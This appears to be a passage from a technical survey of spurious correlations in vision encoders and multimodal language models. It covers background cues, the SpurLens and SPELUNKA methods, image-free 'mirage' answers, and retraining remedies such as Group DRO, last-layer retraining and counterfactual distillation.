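Among the three encoders trained on LAION-2B, the largest made as many background-driven errors as the smallest. Size helped slightly when the objects were small. By the same calculation, errors per 100 pictures fell from 24.8 for the smallest encoder to 23.3 for the middle one and 21.7 for the largest. Among the ViT-L encoders, the one trained on DataComp-1B did best. That dataset has about half as many pictures as LAION-2B, but they were selected more carefully. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that data quality matters as much as model size. But the differences are only a point or two, and the measure misses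 errors caused by an absent background, so the ranking could change under another test.

They also recommend encoders that cut pictures into smaller patches. For encoders trained on DataComp-1B, the background-driven share of errors was 14.2% with 16-by-16-pixel patches and 23.6% with 32-by-32-pixel patches. OpenAI's models differed slightly in the opposite direction, with 15.6% for the smaller patches and 14.0% for the larger ones. When the objects were small, smaller patches did better in both pairs.

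How an encoder combines its patches may matter more than how much data it learns from. Ranasinghe and colleagues trained their own CLIP model, and its accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about 32 points for waterbirds and 33 for landbirds when the background didn't match. They then built a variant called CLIPpy, starting from encoders already trained separately on pictures and text. To summarise a picture, CLIPpy takes the highest value of each feature over all patches instead of using a class token. Its accuracy fell by only 2.0 and 4.1 points after training on 12 million captioned pictures. OpenAI's model, trained on 400 million, lost 18.2 and 8.6 points in the same study. CLIPpy was slightly less accurate than the ordinary CLIP model on waterbirds in front of water, at 76.9% compared with 80.2%.

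Training on web data removes some familiar shortcuts. Yang and colleagues found that CLIP, unlike classifiers trained on CelebA, identified blond men's hair colour no less accurately than other people's. CLIP models still linked pacifiers to babies, perhaps because the two appear together about as often in web photographs as in ImageNet.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the number of pictures, because LAION-2B, DataComp-1B and OpenAI's collection also differ in how their pictures were selected. A better test would train the same model design on random samples of different sizes from one collection, which would keep the strength of every correlation about the same. More pictures could still help then, as they did in the example where a model memorised exceptions through private noise coordinates.

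## Tests of models that answer questions about images

A multimodal language model takes a picture and some text and answers in text. Most such models join an image encoder to a language model already trained on large amounts of text. The encoder of Qwen2-VL, for example, produces one vector for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels. A small network then merges every block of four neighbouring patches into one image token, in the same format as the tokens for words. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 256 patches and becomes 64 image tokens. The language model processes these together with the question and computes a probability for every possible next word. If the question is "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?", the reply depends on whether "Yes" or "No" is more probable. Some models, such as Llama 3.2, connect the image through extra attention layers instead of placing its tokens among the words.

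A street may raise the probability of "Yes" whether or not it contains a hydrant, for instance because caption training linked streets with hydrants. The model may then miss a hydrant in a warehouse or report one on a street that has none. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, found both errors in Llama 3.2. It recognised 96% of the hydrants in street scenes but only 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. Among pictures without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. Unlike an ImageNet classifier, the model could answer "No", so the lack of a suitable label can't explain the false reports.

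### How SpurLens searches for cues

The SpurLens procedure finds such cues automatically. For each object, GPT-4 first lists 32 things that commonly appear in pictures of it. Further questions to GPT-4 remove suggestions that are part of the object, such as the screen of a laptop, or hard to locate in a picture, such as sunlight. OWLv2, a program that can search for any object named in words, then looks for the remaining suggestions in every picture and gives each detection a confidence between 0 and 1. A picture's score for "storm drain", for example, is the highest confidence of any storm drain detected in it, or 0 if OWLv2 detects none. SpurLens ranks the pictures by this score and keeps the K highest and the K lowest, where K is 50 or 100.

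The model being tested then answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about each of these pictures. If all the pictures contain a hydrant, the share of "Yes" answers is the model's accuracy. With K = 100, each end of the ranking produces 300 answers. If 288 are "Yes" at the top and 249 at the bottom, accuracy is 96% with storm drains and 83% without them, a spurious gap of 13 percentage points. To measure false detections, SpurLens repeats the procedure on pictures without hydrants. It computes a gap for every suggested cue and reports the largest.

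The ranking depends on OWLv2, which could itself be biased. Hosseini and colleagues therefore asked people to check the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked pictures for 45 categories. The people agreed with OWLv2 about 93% of the time on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and about 90% of the time on ImageNet. For 20 pairs of object and cue, gaps based on human labels were almost the same as those based on OWLv2, with a correlation of 0.988.

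### Missed objects and false detections

Hosseini and colleagues tested five models on COCO, on 100 ImageNet categories and on Hard ImageNet, which has 15 categories with strong cues. The table shows how often the models recognised objects that were present, averaged over categories. The last two columns are gaps in percentage points.

| Model | COCO, with cue | COCO, without cue | Gap on ImageNet | Gap on Hard ImageNet |
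|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 13.8 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 17.7 | 15.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 15.7 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.9 | 12.6 |

GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop on COCO, 20.4 points. Qwen3.5, the newest of the five, had the smallest drop there, 10.5 points, but larger gaps than Qwen2-VL on the other two collections. A storm drain was the strongest cue for fire hydrants in all five models, with gaps from 11.3 points for Qwen3.5 to 21.3 for GPT-4o-mini.

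The second table shows how often the models reported an object that was absent.

| Model | COCO, with cue | COCO, without cue | ImageNet, with cue | ImageNet, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 13.5% | 1.8% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 6.8% | 0.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 18.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.8% | 2.7% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% | 1.4% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

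On COCO, false detections were roughly five or more times as frequent with the cue as without it. Hosseini and colleagues report a ratio of at least 18 for ImageNet, which is correct for four of the models, but the ratio calculated from their Qwen3.5 figures is about 10. The ratios are also sensitive to rounding when the rate without the cue is as low as 0.2%. The effect also appeared outside yes-or-no questions. When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to describe COCO pictures in detail, it mentioned the absent object in 8.8% of pictures with the cue and 1.4% of those without.

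Selecting the largest gap for each category makes the averages too high, as in the search for CLIP's largest gaps. To estimate by how much, Hosseini and colleagues ranked the pictures at random 16 times and took the largest gap, then repeated this procedure 16 times and averaged the results. For GPT-4o-mini on COCO, random rankings gave a gap of 10.6 points, compared with 20.4 for SpurLens, so up to about half of the reported gap could come from selection. On Hard ImageNet, Qwen2-VL's gap of 5.9 points was hardly larger than the 5.3 from random rankings. Choosing the cue on half of the pictures and measuring the gap on the other half would avoid the problem.

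Two further tests don't have this weakness because other researchers had already chosen the cues. On Spurious ImageNet, whose pictures contain a cue without its object, four of the models falsely detected the object in 3.2% to 12.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% to 2.2% on random ImageNet pictures. On Waterbirds, Hosseini and colleagues defined "waterbird" in the prompt and asked three models whether the picture contained one. The table shows the share of "Yes" answers, which should be 100% in the first two columns and 0% in the others.

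| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 36.0% | 4.0% |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 22.6% | 0.2% |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 61.0% | 29.1% |

Water backgrounds raised the share of "Yes" answers for both kinds of bird in every model. The unusual look of pasted birds can't easily explain this pattern, because all four groups contain them. This result is better evidence that the models rely on the background than the larger set of SpurLens gaps is, though it concerns only one cue.

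Some of the false detections that SpurLens counts may be defensible answers. LLaVA's largest gap on COCO was 83 points, for potted plants, with a vase as the cue. A person shown flowers in a vase might also say "Yes" when asked about a potted plant. COCO's labels also omit some objects, so Hosseini and colleagues excluded keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from this test. Missed objects are also hard to interpret, since cars in pictures without a visible road may be smaller or partly hidden.

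Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models. SpurLens may select a different cue for each model, and it can find only cues that GPT-4 suggests and that appear in enough pictures. The four open models are small, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so these averages don't describe the strongest models of 2026. For Hard ImageNet, the researchers list some results for a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Its gap was 22.7 points for gymnastic horizontal bars, with a foam pit as the cue, but only 2.0 for seat belts. These single figures are imprecise because each uses 50 pictures at each end of the ranking and is again selected as the largest gap.

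### Deleting the object and changing the prompt

Hosseini and colleagues tested whether an object's surroundings alone can produce a "Yes" from three models. They removed every patch that overlapped the object before the encoder processed the picture. With Qwen2-VL, they had to remove whole blocks of 28 by 28 pixels because the model later merges patches in groups of four.

| Model | COCO, with cue | COCO, without cue | Hard ImageNet, with cue | Hard ImageNet, without cue |
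|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 35.3% | 15.1% | 50.2% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 34.8% | 15.1% | 31.5% | 20.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 40.0% | 16.4% | 45.7% | 34.6% |

These false detections are far more frequent than in ordinary pictures without the object. One reason may be that a ski slope still looks like a place for skis after the skis are removed, even if the photograph lacks the one cue that SpurLens selected. Another is that the gap in the patches could reveal the object's outline, as the blacked-out lungs did in chest X-rays. When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL whether anything was wrong with a picture of a howler monkey, it reported a black silhouette but not the missing patches. This makes the outline a less likely explanation, although the test used only one picture. Deleting the fire hydrant left gaps of 11.3 to 12.2 points between pictures with and without the strongest cue.

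Users can change the prompt but not the encoder, so Hosseini and colleagues tried five alternative ways of prompting. The first took a majority vote over three wordings of the question. The second asked the model to describe the picture before asking about the object. The third told the model to look for key details and beware of misleading backgrounds. The fourth added a list of possible cues, and the fifth named only the strongest one. The table gives the gaps, calculated from the published rates, for Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-1.6, in that order. The recognition gaps come from Hard ImageNet and the false-detection gaps from Spurious ImageNet.

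| Prompt | Recognition gap | False-detection gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 6.2 / 10.4 / 6.2 | 8.3 / 8.8 / 10.4 |
| Majority vote | 6.1 / 9.8 / 6.0 | 7.6 / 6.0 / 9.1 |
| Description first | 12.9 / 10.8 / 17.3 | 3.6 / 4.5 / 4.8 |
| General warning | 8.2 / 8.6 / 8.0 | 15.6 / 11.0 / 18.8 |
| List of cues | 10.6 / 10.1 / 13.6 | 5.0 / 3.8 / 9.5 |
| Strongest cue | 8.1 / 9.6 / 6.9 | 4.0 / 8.3 / 8.1 |

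No prompt closed either gap, not even the one that named the strongest cue, which a user would seldom know. Asking for a description first roughly halved the false-detection gap, but it doubled or nearly tripled the recognition gap for two of the models, probably because it made them less likely to answer "Yes". The general warning made false detections more common in pictures with the cue.

### Cues in the image encoder

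Prompts may have had little effect because the information that reaches the language model is already biased. Hosseini and colleagues tested this using only the encoder of Qwen2-VL. They averaged the patch vectors of each Hard ImageNet picture and trained a linear classifier for each category on these averages. The classifiers were less accurate on pictures without the usual cues. In the direct comparison with the complete Qwen2-VL model, their average gap was 8.2 points, similar to the complete model's gap.

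Agreement for individual categories was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.25. The new classifiers could also have learned a shortcut from their own training pictures, as Dreyer and colleagues found with classifiers trained on CLIP's representations. The experiment shows that the encoder's output allows a shortcut even without a language model. It doesn't establish how much of the complete model's error comes from the encoder, which Hosseini and colleagues call "largely" responsible in one place and "partially" responsible in another.

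*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines encoders directly and doesn't need a language model to guess the cues in advance. It studies image search, in which a CLIP-type encoder ranks pictures by how well they match a query. One program writes a caption for every picture, and another extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions. For each object or description, SPELUNKA subtracts its frequency in the whole collection from its frequency among the top-ranked pictures. If 30% of the people in a collection are smiling but 50% of those in the top results for "person" are, smiling is over-represented by 20 percentage points. The method resamples the data 1,000 times and reports the differences that remain distinguishable from zero.

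In a search for "person" in a collection of faces, the encoder AIMv2 over-represented Asian women by 18.7 points and smiling people by 12.3 points. Parent and colleagues repeated the search on a second collection to check whether such differences were specific to the first. The differences went in the same direction for 14 of 15 combinations of encoder and description.

Captions with errors can still show the direction of a difference. Suppose the captioning program mentions a smile in 60% of pictures that show one and wrongly mentions one in 10% of the others. A true difference of 20 points then appears as (0.6 − 0.1) × 20 = 10 points. Parent and colleagues prove that the difference shrinks but keeps its sign for any captioning program that does better than chance, assuming its error rates are the same among the top results as in the whole collection. That assumption fails if a program reports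 hydrants mainly on streets and the top results contain more streets, and the captions could then show a difference that doesn't exist.

SPELUNKA also can't be used to tell whether an association is spurious. For example, a ring may rank high for "jewelry" because it is a clear example of jewelry. And an encoder's ranking of pictures doesn't show how a language model would answer a question about them.

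### Answers about pictures that nobody supplied

Models sometimes report an object even when the picture contains no cue. In the first series of tests, Hosseini and colleagues also asked about completely black pictures. Qwen2-VL reported the object in 5.5% to 6.6% of cases and Llama 3.2 in 4.0% to 4.9%, while LLaVA-1.6 never did. These answers must have come from the question or from a general tendency to say "Yes".

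In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", in 20 categories and sent them to models without any pictures. According to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, they tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Asadi and colleagues call a reply a mirage if it neither mentions the missing picture nor expresses any uncertainty, and they used GPT-5 to judge each reply.

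On average, the models produced mirages, describing pictures they had not been given, for more than 60% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro supplied a Texas licence plate number. When asked to name the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Models detected the missing picture more often in the companies' ordinary chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces, unless the prompt falsely stated that a file was attached.

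Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six image benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Lucky guesses account for some of that accuracy. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without images and 61.5% with them, but random guessing among five options would score 20%. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have depended more on the images. In the paper's counts, it scored 32.1% without them and 68.8% with them, which contradicts the paper's claim that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them.

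The questions evidently contain clues to the answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it scored higher than the leading multimodal models and more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. This reveals a serious flaw in the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the multimodal models failed to use the X-rays when given them.

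As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 23% of MicroVQA, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell to 15.4%. The filter can remove many questions that were answered only by luck, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions. It also keeps the questions whose wording misled all three models, so a score below chance isn't evidence that GPT-5.1 can't use the images.

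Reliance on language and reliance on a visual cue therefore need different tests. SpurLens compares a model's answers to the same question about pictures with and without a storm drain, so a tendency to answer "Yes" because of the wording affects both sets and largely cancels out. A model that ignored pictures would have a spurious gap of zero, but it would also report hydrants as often when they were absent as when they were present. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if the model can tell whether a hydrant is present. The mirage experiment provides no picture, so no visual cue can contribute to the answers.

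Both kinds of cue can occur in one dataset. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (Wu, Huang and Wu, 2025) reports that in a sarcasm-detection dataset, the word "weather" in the text and a ceramic mug in the picture both appeared unusually often with the label "sarcastic".

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training can leave a model relying on language. Let Q be the question, V the picture and A the answer. The best model that ignores the picture has a higher average loss than the best model that uses it, by

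I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Suppose the picture always settles a yes-or-no question. If the answer is equally often "Yes" and "No", ignoring the picture raises the loss by 0.69. If it is "Yes" 95% of the time, the increase is only 0.20, so training provides a weaker incentive to use the picture. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched pictures, so training never penalises a confident answer about one.

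Ahmed and colleagues retrained ten models to decline such questions. They first taught the models to match questions with the right pictures, then showed each question with its correct picture, a black picture, a wrong picture of the same kind and a wrong picture of another kind. Over 15 training runs, the rate of mirages on the three unsuitable kinds of picture fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The retraining also made the models sometimes decline when the picture was correct. In four runs with the same model, this happened for 3.5% to 25.0% of valid pictures.

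Mirages about black pictures disappeared. Most of the remaining ones involved a wrong picture of the same kind as the right one, such as a chest X-ray from another patient. To reject such a picture, a model has to use the picture's details, just as it must to tell an empty street from a street with a hydrant.

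## Retraining experiments: can the reliance be removed?

If a model classifies a duck on land as a landbird, its encoder may never have learned to recognise the bill, or its final layer may give the bill too little weight. Retraining different parts of the model can help distinguish these causes. If refitting only the final layer corrects the answer, the encoder must already have supplied enough information about the bird.

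### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst instead of the average loss:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, ℓ is the loss on one picture, and the sum covers the n_g pictures in group g.

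In the earlier model with a core weight c and a background weight b, the margin is 0.3c + b when the background matches and 0.3c − b for the exceptions. If c is zero, raising b from 0 to 2.94 lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.20, so ordinary training raises b, even though the loss on the exceptions rises from 0.69 to 3.00. Group DRO instead minimizes the loss of the group with the smaller margin. For any value of c, that margin is largest when b is zero, so Group DRO favors ignoring the background.

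In practice, Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm trains on every group, not only the worst one, and gives each group a weight. After each step, it multiplies each weight by exp(η × the group's loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If η = 0.01 and the loss is 3.00 on the exceptions and 0.05 on the matching pictures, the exceptions' weight grows by about 3% relative to the matching pictures' weight at each step.

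Group DRO stops helping once a large network has memorised the exceptions, because the training loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with a strong penalty on large weights or with early stopping. They also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. With C = 1, this adds 0.134 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.017 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The added term doesn't change the gradient within a group, but it makes the algorithm give small groups more weight.

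Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture. It also adjusts the whole network, so even when it works, we can't tell which part caused the reliance.

### Retraining only the final layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first trained a network in the ordinary way, with no group labels. They then kept the encoder unchanged and replaced the final layer with a new one, fitted to a small set of pictures with equal numbers from every group. In such a set, water appears behind half of the waterbirds and half of the landbirds, so it no longer helps predict the label.

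For Waterbirds, the balanced pictures came from the validation set. Because there were few of them compared with the 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50's representation, the researchers penalised the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. They fitted the layer ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% they list for Group DRO. Average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a model stops using a cue that usually helps.

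In another experiment, they trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations and, without retraining the final layer, tested them on ordinary composite pictures and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training pictures | Tested on composite pictures | Tested on grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
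| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched bird recognised birds almost as well as the others when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's scores for a composite picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If a duck adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3, the network gives the wrong answer even though it recognised the duck.

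The last row of the table suggests that the correlation does not cause every error. The network trained on grey backgrounds could not have learned a link between water and waterbirds from these pictures, yet it scored only 75.2% on composite ones. Unfamiliar scenery apparently causes errors too, although the network may also have kept some associations from its earlier training on ImageNet.

### When the encoder is at fault

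ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, so the encoder may have learned to recognise bills before it was given any Waterbirds pictures. To test a network without this advantage, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small one on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. The digit was the cue and the bottom image was the core feature. The design resembles Shah and colleagues' experiment, which joined digits to photographs of cars and trucks.

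When the digit always matched the label, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. The researchers then used balanced pictures to fit a new linear classifier to the network's representation. This classifier was highly accurate when the bottom image was another digit or an item of clothing, but much less accurate when it was a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label only 99% of the time, the core feature was available in the representation in all three cases.

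Retraining the final layer can correct the model only if the encoder has kept the relevant information, and the encoder may not keep it when a much simpler cue predicts the label perfectly. The experiment also shows a problem with testing a model by deleting part of the image. Blacking out the digit still gives the model evidence, because an empty area looks more like a 1 than a 0.

With texture, too, the final layer is only part of the problem. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 21.4% of Geirhos and colleagues' mixed pictures by shape rather than texture. Refitting its final layer on repainted photographs raised this to 34.0%, about a fifth of the gain from training the whole network on them, which gave 81.4%. Refitting also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

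A follow-up by Izmailov and colleagues (2022), which Kirichenko and colleagues summarise, used last-layer retraining to compare encoders. On several problems, ordinary training produced representations about as useful as those from specialised methods such as Group DRO. This suggests that much of Group DRO's benefit on those problems comes from how the model weights its features. But a linear classifier that succeeds on balanced data proves only that the representation contains the relevant information, not that the original model used it or learned it from the biased pictures.

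The balanced pictures also have to be ones the encoder wasn't trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues report that reusing training pictures works considerably less well. A network that has memorised a picture of a duck on land already classifies it correctly, so retraining the final layer on that picture can't make the layer rely on bills.

### What methods without group labels use instead

Recording the background of every training picture is expensive, and developers can't record a cue they don't know about. Some methods therefore use a model's mistakes to find pictures that lack the usual match between cue and label. In Just Train Twice, a developer trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the pictures the first misclassified.

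The length of the first training run matters a great deal. A network that has memorised every training picture, as Sagawa and colleagues' network had after 300 passes, makes no mistakes on those pictures that retraining could use. Researchers usually choose when to stop by measuring worst-group accuracy on validation pictures, which requires group labels.

The table lists what each method used in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison. Balanced subsampling means discarding training pictures until all groups are the same size. Spread Spurious Attribute uses labelled validation pictures to estimate which group each training picture belongs to.

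| Method | Group labels on training pictures | Group labels on validation pictures | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | None | To choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Balanced subsampling | All | To choose settings | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | None | To train and choose settings | 89.0% | 89.8% |
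| Group DRO | All | To choose settings | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | None | To train and choose settings | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Ordinary training is the only method here that used no group labels, which makes the others look better. Puli and colleagues reached 72.8% on CelebA with ordinary training when they used group labels to choose its settings by worst-group accuracy. The two papers' procedures may differ in other ways, but choosing the settings this way could account for a large part of the improvement. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group labels should use them for training as well as for choosing settings.

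In another follow-up that Kirichenko and colleagues describe, Qiu and colleagues (2023) removed the need for a balanced set. They held out random training pictures and refitted the final layer on them, giving more weight to those with a high loss. This reduces the need for group labels, but a picture can also have a high loss because it is blurred or mislabeled.

A person can also describe the mistakes in words. In *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024), users see correctly and incorrectly classified pictures of one category side by side and complete the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it." If someone enters "water background", CLIP scores how well each picture matches the phrase. The system then divides the pictures at a threshold score, shows the user how well the phrase separates errors from correct answers, and reweights the training data accordingly.

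In tests with 26 non-experts, a few minutes of this feedback raised accuracy on the worst groups by an average of 17.1%. An expert also used the system to find 31 difficult subgroups in ImageNet. Retraining raised the average worst-case accuracy across them from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2%. The method replaces thousands of group labels with a short phrase, but it still requires labelled validation pictures, a person who notices the pattern, and a version of CLIP that can detect it. CLIP also has spurious associations, so it could sort some pictures by the wrong feature.

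### Penalising evidence outside the object

If developers know where the object is in a picture, they can train the model to rely less on everything else, for example by penalising input gradients outside the object. Older versions of this method needed people to mark the relevant region in every picture. In *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026) instead took the region from an image-editing program.

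The program changes the surroundings of an object according to a written request. The researchers compare the original and edited pictures pixel by pixel and treat the parts that hardly changed as the object. This gives a mask M, with 1 for the object and 0 elsewhere. The training loss becomes

L = classification loss + α ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∂S/∂x‖²

where S is the score for the correct label, x is the picture and ⊙ multiplies the two grids pixel by pixel. The second term sums the squared gradients outside the object, and α sets its strength.

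With standard training, a ResNet-50 was 62.2% accurate on Waterbirds. Adding the edited pictures raised its accuracy to 71.4%, and adding the gradient penalty raised it to 80.7% on average. These are overall accuracies, so they can't be compared with the worst-group figures above and don't show how much accuracy improved for the rarest group. On ordinary photographs of 200 bird species, the penalty added only 0.3 percentage points.

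Nagano and colleagues tested whether the mask itself mattered, but only in a task where a network had to locate birds. Accuracy was 65.1% with the correct mask, 60.5% with a random one and 61.1% when they penalised gradients over the whole picture. A similar control on Waterbirds would have made the 9.3-point gain easier to interpret. On Waterbirds, they enlarged and shrank the masks by up to 30%, and accuracy changed by less than one point.

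In theory, a network could also satisfy the penalty and still depend on the background if its score has levelled off, as in the earlier example with water.

Other methods guide a transformer's attention towards regions that people have marked. A developer could, for example, penalise the model whenever more than a tenth of its attention falls outside the object. But Darcet and colleagues found that large transformers store information about the whole picture in background patches. Attention to such a patch may retrieve information about the duck, so penalising it could remove useful evidence. Both kinds of penalty also depend on accurate masks, and a mask can't help when the model uses the wrong property of the right region, as in the glaucoma example.

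### Removing one cue can strengthen another

Most of these experiments concern a single cue. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues made the UrbanCars dataset to study two at once. Each picture shows a car on an urban or country background, with a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In the training pictures, the background and the second object each match the car type 95% of the time, independently of each other.

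| Background | Extra object | Share of training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% |
| Doesn't match | Matches | 4.75% |
| Matches | Doesn't match | 4.75% |
| Doesn't match | Doesn't match | 0.25% |

Worst-group accuracy usually reflects only the pictures where both cues mislead. Li and colleagues therefore measured separately how far accuracy fell below its ordinary level when only the background was unusual, when only the object was, and when both were. They report that many existing methods, including some designed to combat shortcuts, reduced reliance on one cue while increasing reliance on the other.

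Gradient starvation is one possible explanation. Suppose a model has only these two cues, both of size 1, and starts with zero weights and a step size of 1. After two steps of ordinary training, each cue has a weight of about 0.71. If a developer balances the backgrounds so that they carry no information, the extra object's weight reaches about 0.79 in two steps, because the background no longer reduces the loss that drives the weight's growth. With enough training, the extra object's weight approaches 2.94 in both versions. The effect is temporary in this example, but real training often stops early.

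Li and colleagues also found a natural example of several cues in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters naming a factory or a contact person. None of the validation pictures of cartons do, so the standard test couldn't reveal the shortcut. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation picture, the overall accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

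A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures to reduce its reliance on texture gained 52 points on cartons, which suggests that it relied on the watermark more than the ordinary network did. But its overall accuracy fell by only 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary network, which suggests the opposite. The smaller drop may be partly due to its lower starting accuracy of 60.1%. The two networks differed on cartons by six of the 50 validation pictures, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that reducing reliance on texture increased reliance on the watermark.

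The researchers' own remedy alters the training pictures separately for each cue. For example, it repaints pictures to reduce reliance on texture and adds watermarks to reduce reliance on those. It needs no labels for individual pictures, but the developer has to know which kinds of cue to alter.

Training a model to resist adversarial examples can also increase its reliance on a spurious feature. This adversarial training uses pictures with small alterations chosen to cause errors. In the two-feature model, an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.2 reduces the core feature's guaranteed size from 0.3 to 0.1 and the background's from 1 to 0.8. The background goes from about three times as strong as the core feature to eight times. At a limit of 0.3, the attacker can erase the core feature.

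Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi reported this kind of trade-off at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, so some of the cues Singla and Feizi found in their adversarially trained network may matter less to ordinary networks.

### A comparison with very few exceptions

Delzer and Bender compared Group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods that use explanations of the model's decisions. To match conditions in medicine, where data are scarce, they kept most of their datasets to 800 training and 200 validation pictures. The smallest groups had only eight pictures for training and two for validation. The cues included the opacity of a watermark on faces, the colouring of tissue images from different hospitals, and the gender of people whose hair colour the network had to identify.

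Two of the methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, start by finding a direction v in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the cue. To do this, they compare pictures of the same class with and without it. P-ClArC then changes each representation a to

a′ = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

where z is the average representation of pictures without the cue, I is the identity matrix and v has length 1. If v is (0, 1), a is (2, 5) and z is (1, 1), the result is (2, 1), so the cue's value becomes the same for every picture. RR-ClArC leaves the representation in place and penalises the model during further training if its output changes along v.

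The third method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), edits each picture until the model changes its answer. Suppose the model switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" when only the watermark becomes bolder. A teacher, who would normally be a human expert, recognises that the face still isn't smiling, and CFKD adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label. This creates new exceptions without requiring group labels.

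All five methods started from the same biased networks. The table gives averages over the nine datasets, calculated from the published results with correct group labels. The middle column weights the four groups in each dataset equally.

| Method | Average accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
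| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy over groups on six of the nine datasets. The explanation-based methods did best overall, although Group DRO and P-ClArC were almost equal in accuracy on the worst group.

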